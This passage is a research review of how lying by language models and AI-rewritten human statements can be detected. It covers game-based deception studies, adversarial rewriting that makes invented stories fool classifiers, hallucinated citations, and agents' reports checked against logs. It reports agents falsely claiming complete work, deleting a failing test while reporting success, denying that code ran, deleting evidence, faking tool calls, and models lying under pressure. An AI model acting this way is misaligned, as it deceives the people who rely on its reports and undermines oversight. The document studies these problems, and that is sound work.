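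*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 more recent models. Wolves know who the other wolves are and try to pass as villagers, and everyone debates and votes on whom to eliminate. Some villagers have special roles, such as the seer, who learns other players' identities at night and reports them by day. Cui and colleagues compared 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, because comparing all wolves with all villagers would partly measure the difference between players who have reports to give and players who do not.

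In counts of words from a list of Chinese expressions, adjusted for the model and the length of each statement, wolves scored higher on both certainty and uncertainty, by 0.074 and 0.072 matches per 100 words, and they hedged more. These differences are far too small to use on a single statement, since 0.074 per 100 words is about one extra match in 1,350 words.

Emotional intensification separated the two roles best, with an AUC of about 0.57, but the separation depended almost entirely on one word, *tai* ("too"). A wolf who called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" was evaluating a claim, but the software counted the word as emotion. When Cui and colleagues removed *tai* from the list, the difference between wolves and villagers fell from 0.139 to 0.002. Automated counts of sensory or contextual words could go wrong in the same way, which is a good reason to use trained raters.

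Three people who knew the game also rated 392 of the statements without seeing the speakers' roles. Wolves scored 0.42 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 3, for defending themselves at disproportionate length. They also scored higher for emotional emphasis, presenting themselves as trustworthy, and focusing on themselves. The raters agreed closely with one another. But Cui and colleagues designed these scales for the study and chose most of them after seeing earlier results. None of the scales is a CBCA or reality monitoring criterion.

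A separate test had the tightest controls. Six models, including the newer Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each wrote speeches for the same 200 moments in past games, once as a villager and once as a wolf told to sound like a villager. With the model and the preceding discussion held constant, the wolf versions contained 0.164 more expressions of certainty per 100 words. The prompt changed both the role and the instruction about how to speak, so either could have caused the difference. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true, and they describe their findings as language associated with a role, not as verified lying.

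In another game, models deceived mainly by equivocating, with vague statements they could later deny, and seldom told outright lies. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crew members and then discuss the killings with the survivors. All the agents ran on Llama 3.2. If models generally deceive this way, their lies might contain fewer checkable details, as the verifiability approach predicts for people.

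Milkowski and Weninger, however, attribute the vagueness to a conflict between training for factual accuracy and the demands of the game, not to fear of being checked. They classified the strategies without counting details, and Llama 3.2 is a small, older model that may have been unable to construct a detailed lie.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares model liars with human ones. A language model read transcripts of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, and tried to name the players in the mafia. It was less accurate in 35 games between models than in games between people. The models may have lied more skilfully, or their honest players may have sounded more like their dishonest ones. Either way, cues that help with human players seem to help less with models.

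Hedging has the most consistent direction across these studies, since deceptive roles hedged more in both the Italian and the Chinese game. Length is less consistent, as Mistral's wrong answers were longer than its correct ones, while GPT-4.1's deceptive agent gave shorter answers than its truthful one. A researcher who counted both errors and lies as "deceptive" might find no difference in length.

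### The missing experiment

None of these studies used trained raters to score a model's accounts with CBCA or reality monitoring in cases where the researchers knew both what had happened and what the model believed. Nobody appears to have run that experiment, although it would be feasible.

Suppose a model works as a travel agent and books a hotel through a system that logs every step. A card payment fails, the first hotel fills up, and the model books a second one. The log establishes what happened, and researchers can separately vary what the model believes, for instance by showing it a confirmation with the wrong date in half of the bookings. They then ask the model for a 150-word account of the booking. Some prompts give it a reason to mislead the customer, such as an overspent budget, without telling it to be vague, vivid or evasive.

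| | Account agrees with the log | Account contradicts the log |
|---|---|---|
| Account agrees with the model's belief | Honest and true | Honest mistake |
| Account contradicts the model's belief | Attempted lie that happens to be true | Successful lie |

Comparing the columns tests accuracy, and comparing the rows tests honesty. Velutharambath and colleagues similarly separated belief from fact for arguments written by people.

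The hardest part is establishing what the model believes. The researchers could ask it about each booking several times in neutral conversations, with different wording, and keep only the bookings on which its answers agree. All the accounts should come from the same model and have the same length, since length alone can separate right answers from wrong ones. The raters should not know which account belongs in which cell, and the researchers should report the score for each criterion as well as the total.

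The number of accounts depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.5, close to the average for reality monitoring in people, requires 63 accounts per group, or 252 for all four cells. Detecting d = 0.2 requires about 390 per group. A model can write the accounts in minutes, but trained raters would need weeks to score them. Each account should describe a different booking, because 63 versions of the same story would not be 63 independent tests.

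The argument from causes implies one difference between honest and dishonest accounts. Honest ones might score higher for context and complications, because a model giving an honest account could copy the failed payment from the log, while a model giving a dishonest one might have to invent complications. To test whether copying is the reason, the researchers could remove the log from the conversation before asking for the account. If the difference disappeared, the raters would have been detecting the presence of a record, which an investigator with access to it could simply read.

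## Human statements rewritten by a language model

Many people now use a language model to word their accounts of events they remember or have invented. The person's memory can still affect what the statement contains, but the model's style also affects which cues reach the reader.

Suppose the woman in the café asks a chatbot to prepare her first account for her insurer, and it returns this made-up version:

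> I returned to my table at half past three and discovered that my bag was missing. I had gone back to the counter because the card machine had stopped working and the assistant needed cash. Earlier, a man with a wet umbrella had asked to sit beside me, so I had moved my bag to the wall side.

The new version keeps the card machine and the umbrella but leaves out the stranger's exact words, her annoyance about the coat, and her admission that she couldn't say whether he was still there. It also changes "about three. No, later" to half past three, a time she never gave. A CBCA rater would score this version lower than the original, although both describe the same theft. If she had invented the theft, the chatbot could just as easily have added a correction and a quotation.

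### Lies rewritten for a particular judge

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested whether rewriting by a language model makes invented stories more convincing. The study used 505 stories from Hippocorpus, 243 recalled and 262 imagined. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the imagined stories to seem truthful, either without guidance or with advice drawn from research on the verifiability approach. The recalled stories were not changed.

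In the first experiment, 981 people read ten stories each. Some judged honesty directly, while others rated only how detailed each story was, the single cue that Verschuere and colleagues recommend. Two programs also classified the stories: a language model trained further on Hippocorpus, and a simpler classifier that counts words and short phrases. In the second experiment, a newer model, GPT-4o, was told about the judge it had to convince, either readers who rate detail or the word-counting classifier.

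In the table, a positive d means that readers gave true stories higher ratings than invented ones.

| Version of the invented stories | Honesty ratings (d) | Detail ratings (d) | Trained language model | Word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.07 | 0.30 | 78% | 64% |
| Rewritten without guidance | −0.25 | 0.21 | 71% | 64% |
| Rewritten with advice on verifiability | No better than chance | No better than chance | 77% | 65% |
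| Aimed at human readers | – | −0.04 | – | 63% |
| Aimed at the word-counting classifier | – | 0.36 | – | 51% |

The first experiment provides limited evidence about human readers. Even with the original stories, a d of 0.30 corresponds to only about 56% correct judgements, so accuracy could not fall much before reaching chance. The drop to 0.21 is also too small to show that rewriting reduced accuracy. Readers who judged honesty directly found the unguided rewrites more truthful than the true stories, although the rewrites were about a third shorter.

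The second experiment is more convincing. Readers who rated detail could still tell true stories from invented ones when GPT-4o aimed its rewrites at the software, but not when it aimed them at people. The word-counting classifier showed the reverse pattern. So a rewrite worked when it targeted what the judge relied on. This is a problem for CBCA, because its criteria are public and coached liars can already use them.

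GPT-4o achieved this without changing the story. Another 244 people rated how realistically each version followed from the summary it was based on, and the rewrites scored 3.83 and 3.85 out of 5, almost the same as the originals' 3.89.

However, Kleinberg and colleagues compared rewritten lies with unedited true stories, but honest people use chatbots too. They also didn't warn readers that a model might have rewritten some stories.

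### People and a model rewriting in both directions

Pfründer and colleagues had true stories rewritten as well. They trained a classifier on Hippocorpus that classified 78% of unseen stories correctly. They kept only stories it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, and shortened them to about 500 characters. A person or the language model Llama 3.3 then rewrote the stories to try to reverse the classifier's label, while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length. Each had up to ten attempts per story and saw the new label and confidence after every attempt.

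The researchers dropped model sequences with rewrites that were too short, people who failed attention checks, and the 70 human rewrites that matched the original summaries least well. That left 501 sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

Llama made 90.6% of the lies pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people, and needed fewer attempts. But it made only 4.2% of the truths look false, compared with 52.2% for people.

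After Llama rewrote the statements, the classifier was right only 46% of the time, yet its AUC was 0.77. It still tended to score true stories higher than invented ones, but it put nearly all stories of both kinds on the truthful side of its cut-off. By the earlier formulas, a better cut-off could raise accuracy to about 70%. To choose that cut-off, an examiner would need to know that a model had rewritten the statements and how.

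### Cues that survived, disappeared or appeared

Pfründer and colleagues used software to count 30 features before and after rewriting. The table gives the average change for some of them, combining both directions. The first six rows are in percentage points of all words, and the last three are counts of different items.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory words | +0.23 | +0.59 |
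| Positive words | −0.09 | +1.84 |
| Words for place, movement and time | −0.59 | −2.05 |
| Words about thinking | +0.26 | −1.77 |
| "I" and "we" | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| References to other people, such as "she" or "they" | +0.04 | −1.19 |
| Named people | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Named places | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Times and dates | −0.27 | −0.65 |

The rewrites preserved names of people and places best, probably because the instructions required keeping the main facts. An analyst using the verifiability approach would therefore find much the same people and places to check, but fewer mentions of when things happened. In one example, Llama kept the name of the restaurant where the writer took a niece for breakfast, but left out that the writer picked her up at about nine.

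The software also calculated a reality monitoring score, which adds sensory, contextual and emotional words and subtracts words about thinking. People raised this score by 0.81 when they wanted a lie to sound true, and lowered it by 2.96 when they wanted a truth to sound false. Llama raised it in both cases, by 2.26 and 2.57 respectively.

The higher scores do not mean that Llama's versions looked more like memories. Contextual words became less common and sensory words increased only slightly, so most of the rise must have come from fewer words about thinking and more emotional words, which increased by about two percentage points (calculated by subtraction). Emotion and signs of thinking were the two weakest criteria in the meta-analysis by Gancedo and colleagues, while Llama removed some time information, one of the strongest criteria.

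Counting words also misses several CBCA criteria, such as spontaneous corrections, reported conversation and admissions of poor memory. Neither experiment used trained raters to look for these features, so nobody knows how often a model removes them from a true account or adds them to a false one.

### Why the rewrites sounded truthful

Llama may have made lies sound true simply because it rewrites everything in a style that the classifier associates with truth. To test this, Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama, without mentioning deception, to paraphrase the same stories once. This paraphrasing turned 35.4% of the lies into apparent truths, but only 0.8% of the truths into apparent lies.

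When Llama was told to make a lie sound true, it succeeded 53.8% of the time on its first attempt, about 18 percentage points more than with plain paraphrase. The success rate rose to 90.6% with further attempts and feedback, which a claimant would rarely get from an insurer's software.

Choosing only high-confidence stories could also exaggerate the shift towards truth, because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle on a second measurement. But selection alone doesn't easily explain the shift, because the true stories had equally extreme scores and plain paraphrase lowered the classifier's confidence in them by only about one percentage point, compared with 32 points for the lies.

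Pfründer and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to truth because it has not learned what deceptive writing looks like. They suggest this is because developers' honesty training focuses on factual accuracy, so a model might equate deception with false content, which the task did not allow it to add. They also point out that a full rewrite can remove many small signs of lying at once, which leaves the classifier little evidence that the text is deceptive.

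Llama's usual style may simply resemble the recalled stories in the features this classifier uses, which would explain the plain paraphrases equally well. The default was also weaker in Qwen 3. In the tests used to choose a rewriter, Qwen 3 lowered the classifier's confidence in true stories by about 17 points on average, compared with fewer than 10 for Llama. All the models tested were open models without step-by-step reasoning, and they received one type of prompt, with no worked examples. Stronger models might be better at making true stories sound false.

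The results also depend on a single classifier, which was right only 51% to 59% of the time on four other collections, including hotel reviews and trial testimony. It had apparently learned what distinguishes recalled from imagined stories in Hippocorpus, so text that it misclassifies would not necessarily fool a forensic psychologist. In the experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, unguided rewriting lowered one classifier's accuracy by seven points and left the other's unchanged.

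### Help with remembering as well as wording

A person who asks a model to write a statement may also accept facts the model supplies. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a silent 36-second film of a shop robbery and then wrote witness statements with help from GPT-4. Some submitted GPT-4's text unchanged, while others wrote everything themselves and used it only to improve the structure or language.

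GPT-4 added mentions of sounds to one participant's statement. The participant noticed the mistake and had it corrected, but was unsure about other added details and did not know how to correct them. An analyst would probably count details like these as signs of perception, even if the model had added them.

For about half of the participants, the researchers told GPT-4 to ask open questions based on an eyewitness interviewing guide. Several participants said that its questions, for instance about clothing, drew out details they would otherwise have omitted. Such details can be accurate and useful to the police, but an examiner cannot tell from the finished statement which details the witness volunteered and which came in reply to a question.

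Both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a test of facts from the film. Because everyone used GPT-4, the study cannot show whether GPT-4's help made the statements less accurate.

### The speaker's own words in a forensic assessment

A statement that a model has rewritten is no more suitable for CBCA than a police summary. Any polish or hesitation in it may come from the model. The examiner needs a new account, given in a recorded interview without the written statement at hand, and should score only that account.

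A new interview may not remove all of the model's influence. A liar may have memorised the chatbot's version, and an honest witness may have read it so often that a detail the chatbot added now feels like a memory. The examiner should therefore ask about chatbot use when reconstructing the statement's history, and request the drafts and the conversation. Someone preparing a claim about symptoms can also ask a chatbot what to say, but there is little evidence that this works. *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025) found ChatGPT 3.5's answers about psychosis and feigned illness mostly accurate, but did not test whether anyone could use them to fool an examiner.

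Software might be able to recognise the rewriting. Pfründer and colleagues trained classifiers that distinguished Llama's rewrites from the originals almost perfectly, compared with about 70% to 77% accuracy for human rewrites. That result covers only one model. Llama had rewritten both true and invented stories, so flagging a statement would show only that the claimant probably had help.

### Rules for courts and problems for asylum claims

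The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report on civil cases in England and Wales, proposed a new declaration for lawyers who help to prepare trial witness statements. They would have to declare that AI had not generated the content, including by rephrasing, strengthening or diluting the evidence. They would not have to declare the use of AI for transcription. New South Wales already requires affidavits and witness statements to include a statement that AI did not generate their content.

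The Bar Council, which represents barristers, supported the proposed rule. In a response quoted by the law firm CMS, it warned that an AI-assisted statement could contain conclusions the witness would not have reached alone. In October, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026) reported the Council's final recommendation that the court be told when AI has helped to prepare a witness statement. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* say it is unclear what counts as AI "influencing" evidence, and that even routine preparation might qualify.

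A declaration would alert a forensic examiner to the problem, but the examiner still would not have the original wording. Even a statement prepared without AI may be in a lawyer's words, because some English courts let lawyers take the main responsibility for drafting it from their notes. The Civil Justice Council warned that AI-prepared statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses. Such records would also give an examiner something closer to the witness's own account.

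Asylum applicants have especially good reasons to use a model, because many have to describe frightening events in a language they speak badly, often with little legal help. If a chatbot changes "it was cold, maybe after the new year" to "January", and the applicant later says "February" in an interview, an official may take the difference for a lie. A dishonest applicant can also use a chatbot to get equally polished prose. Pfründer and colleagues warn that translating, summarizing or retelling a false account might also make it look true to a classifier, even when nobody intends that.

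Officials need an asylum applicant's original words to tell whether an inconsistency came from the applicant or from the software, even without a validated way to score asylum claims. The Civil Justice Council suggested allowing machine translation of witness statements in civil cases if the parties name the tool, since the other side can then check the translation against the foreign-language text. Asylum authorities could make a similar check possible by recording applicants in their own language before anyone translates or rewrites what they say.

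## Checking machine claims against records

Checking a language model's claims, like comparing a translation with a recording, requires no theory about how honest people talk. If a model writes that a hotel has a lift, anyone can phone the hotel to find out, and the answer does not depend on how the model produced the claim. An analyst using the verifiability approach only counts the details that somebody could check, without checking them.

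### Precise references to papers that do not exist

Academic references are among the easiest details to check because they give an author, a title and a year. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. The share of titles they could not find was stable until late 2022, then rose sharply. Some real titles never match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over the earlier rate. Using data up to August, they estimated that papers in four large collections would include 146,932 invented references in 2025.

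Many of these references look convincing, and a reader who trusts familiar names is easy to fool. When an invented title carried a real researcher's name, that researcher had, on average, 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references.

Newer models can make the problem worse by citing more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares 2025 and 2026 models from three Chinese developers, tested without internet access. In one pair, the share of references that were fake fell from 22.2% to 14.7%, but the newer model cited so much more that it gave more fake references per answer. An analyst who counted checkable details would have preferred the newer model's answers.

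Checkable details also don't help if nobody checks them. Zhao and colleagues looked at the published versions of biology preprints that contained invented references, and 85.3% of those references were still there.

### Splitting an answer into single claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole text is not much use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a procedure that researchers still build on. A person or a program splits the text into short claims, each with one piece of information, and looks for each claim in a chosen source. The score is

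supported claims / all claims

Suppose a model writes that a hotel opened in 1921 and has 40 rooms and a lift. The hotel's records confirm the rooms and the lift but give 1931 as the opening year. Two of the three claims match the records, so the score is 67%, although the sentence as a whole is false.

Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the claims against Wikipedia. The score, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, was 58% overall and fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Those results describe a 2023 model, but the limits of the score still apply. A true claim that is missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported. The score doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by leaving out anything doubtful. Every claim also has equal weight, so a statement to an insurer with nine true details about a café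 and one invented theft would score 90%.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a current successor, also checks the sources that a model cites. It contains 950 difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Models must cite a source for each factual claim. For all subjects except programming, a program checks whether the source exists, then reads it to see whether it supports the claim.

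The second check, whether the cited source supports the claim, matters more. On research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of its claims. In one case the program caught, a model cited a real paper about a set of factual questions and wrote that the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper required answers that do not change over time.

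The checking program makes mistakes too. It agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether a source was real, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

A model that checks claims from memory is much less reliable. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, without web search, accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one test set and 42% in another. The paper's own system, a small model trained to decide when to search, still accepted 42% and 36%. Asking a second chatbot whether the first was right is therefore a poor substitute for opening the source.

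### A memoir checked against a life

Encyclopedias and journals cover few private lives. In 2025 the author Heather Renze used several OpenAI models to draft 366 first-person daily entries about her life for a gift book. The recorded inputs were a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) describes how a language model later compared the main scene of each entry with her memoirs, published writing, talks and other records.

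| Verdict | What the comparison found | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Records support the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real people or settings in a scene without support | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records corresponds to the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | Records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

354 entries, or 96.7%, failed verification. Some may still be true, because a real scene that nobody wrote down would also fail. The rate is high partly because the prompt asked for personal memories but supplied very few.

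The largest group shows why a checker has to check the event itself. Renze did work at the software company Evernote, and a scene set there has the kind of context that counts toward credibility in CBCA. A reader who confirmed her employer might then believe the rest of the scene.

In a later test on 60 of the days, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic received the same inputs as in 2025, and none of their scenes passed. The OpenAI model then received excerpts from Renze's records, with instructions to use only supported material and to state what was unknown. Ten of its scenes passed and 50 (83.3%) failed. The raters in this test saw only excerpts from the records, so they may have failed some scenes that the full records support.

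The audit covers one person's life, and that person also wrote the audit. She settled four disputed points herself, so the record partly depends on her memory. Language models gave nearly all the ratings. Two further models each rated 60 of the original entries and agreed with the first model on whether the scene passed in 95% and 98% of cases. High agreement is expected, however, when almost every entry fails. The models disagreed much more about the type of failure, and the share rated "weak" ranged from 43% to 82%, so the 62% is only a rough figure.

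### Agents' reports and their logs

Renze had to assemble her records years after the events. When an AI agent works on a computer, software can record each action as it happens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and final report an agent writes from the log of the actions it carried out. The report can be checked against this log, a kind of ground truth that is rare in criminal cases.

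Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on five tasks that required reviewing every file in a folder, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. They used logs to check which files the agents opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The table shows what the agents reported in those runs.

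| Final report | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. A language model classified the wording of the reports, but software used the logs to determine which files each agent had opened. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

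In ordinary use, serious cases seem to be much rarer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to look for misleading reports in 4,788 real, public programming sessions and found severe ones in 1.8% of them. In one case, an agent asked to update a set of software tests could not get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and then listed the update as complete. The user could have found the deletion by comparing the report with the record of changes.

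A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes experiments in which agents sometimes ran unwanted code that researchers had placed in their working folders. Agents mentioned the problem in thirteen final reports, and in three of these they denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file that the code had created, so anyone who inspected only the finished folder could have missed what happened. The separate logs still contained a record of it.

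Agents may also tamper with the record of their actions. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 hacking incident. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence that agents had faked tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software.

### Accuracy and honesty

A log can show that a report is false without showing why. An agent that falsely claims to have read every file may have lost track of what it opened, or training may have taught it to end every task with a confident summary. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by defining a false claim of completion without reference to intent.

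A true statement can also be meant to mislead. A model that has overspent a customer's travel budget could tell him, correctly, that his first card payment failed, so that he blames the bank for the higher price. Checking the payment log would show only that the statement is true.

An investigator needs evidence of what the model took to be true before calling a false statement a lie. In the case of the deleted test, there is some evidence, because the agent mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning just before it wrote its summary.

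*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs by asking about the same fact under different conditions. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as improving a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, plus two more times for yes-or-no questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy.

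The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that answers 9% both when asked neutrally and when pressured is honest but wrong. A model that answers 11.4% when asked neutrally but 4% when pressured has an accurate belief and is lying about it. Checking the 9% and 4% answers against official figures would show only that both are false.

In a comparison of 27 models in early 2025, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie somewhat more. A test of accuracy alone would have made these models look more trustworthy.

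A model's consistent answers to neutral prompts are only indirect evidence of what it believes. As Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue, a prompt can change what a model treats as true. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that might do this. They also built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not test for it separately. Because MASK covers only false statements, an agent that kept quiet about the files it had not opened would not count as lying.
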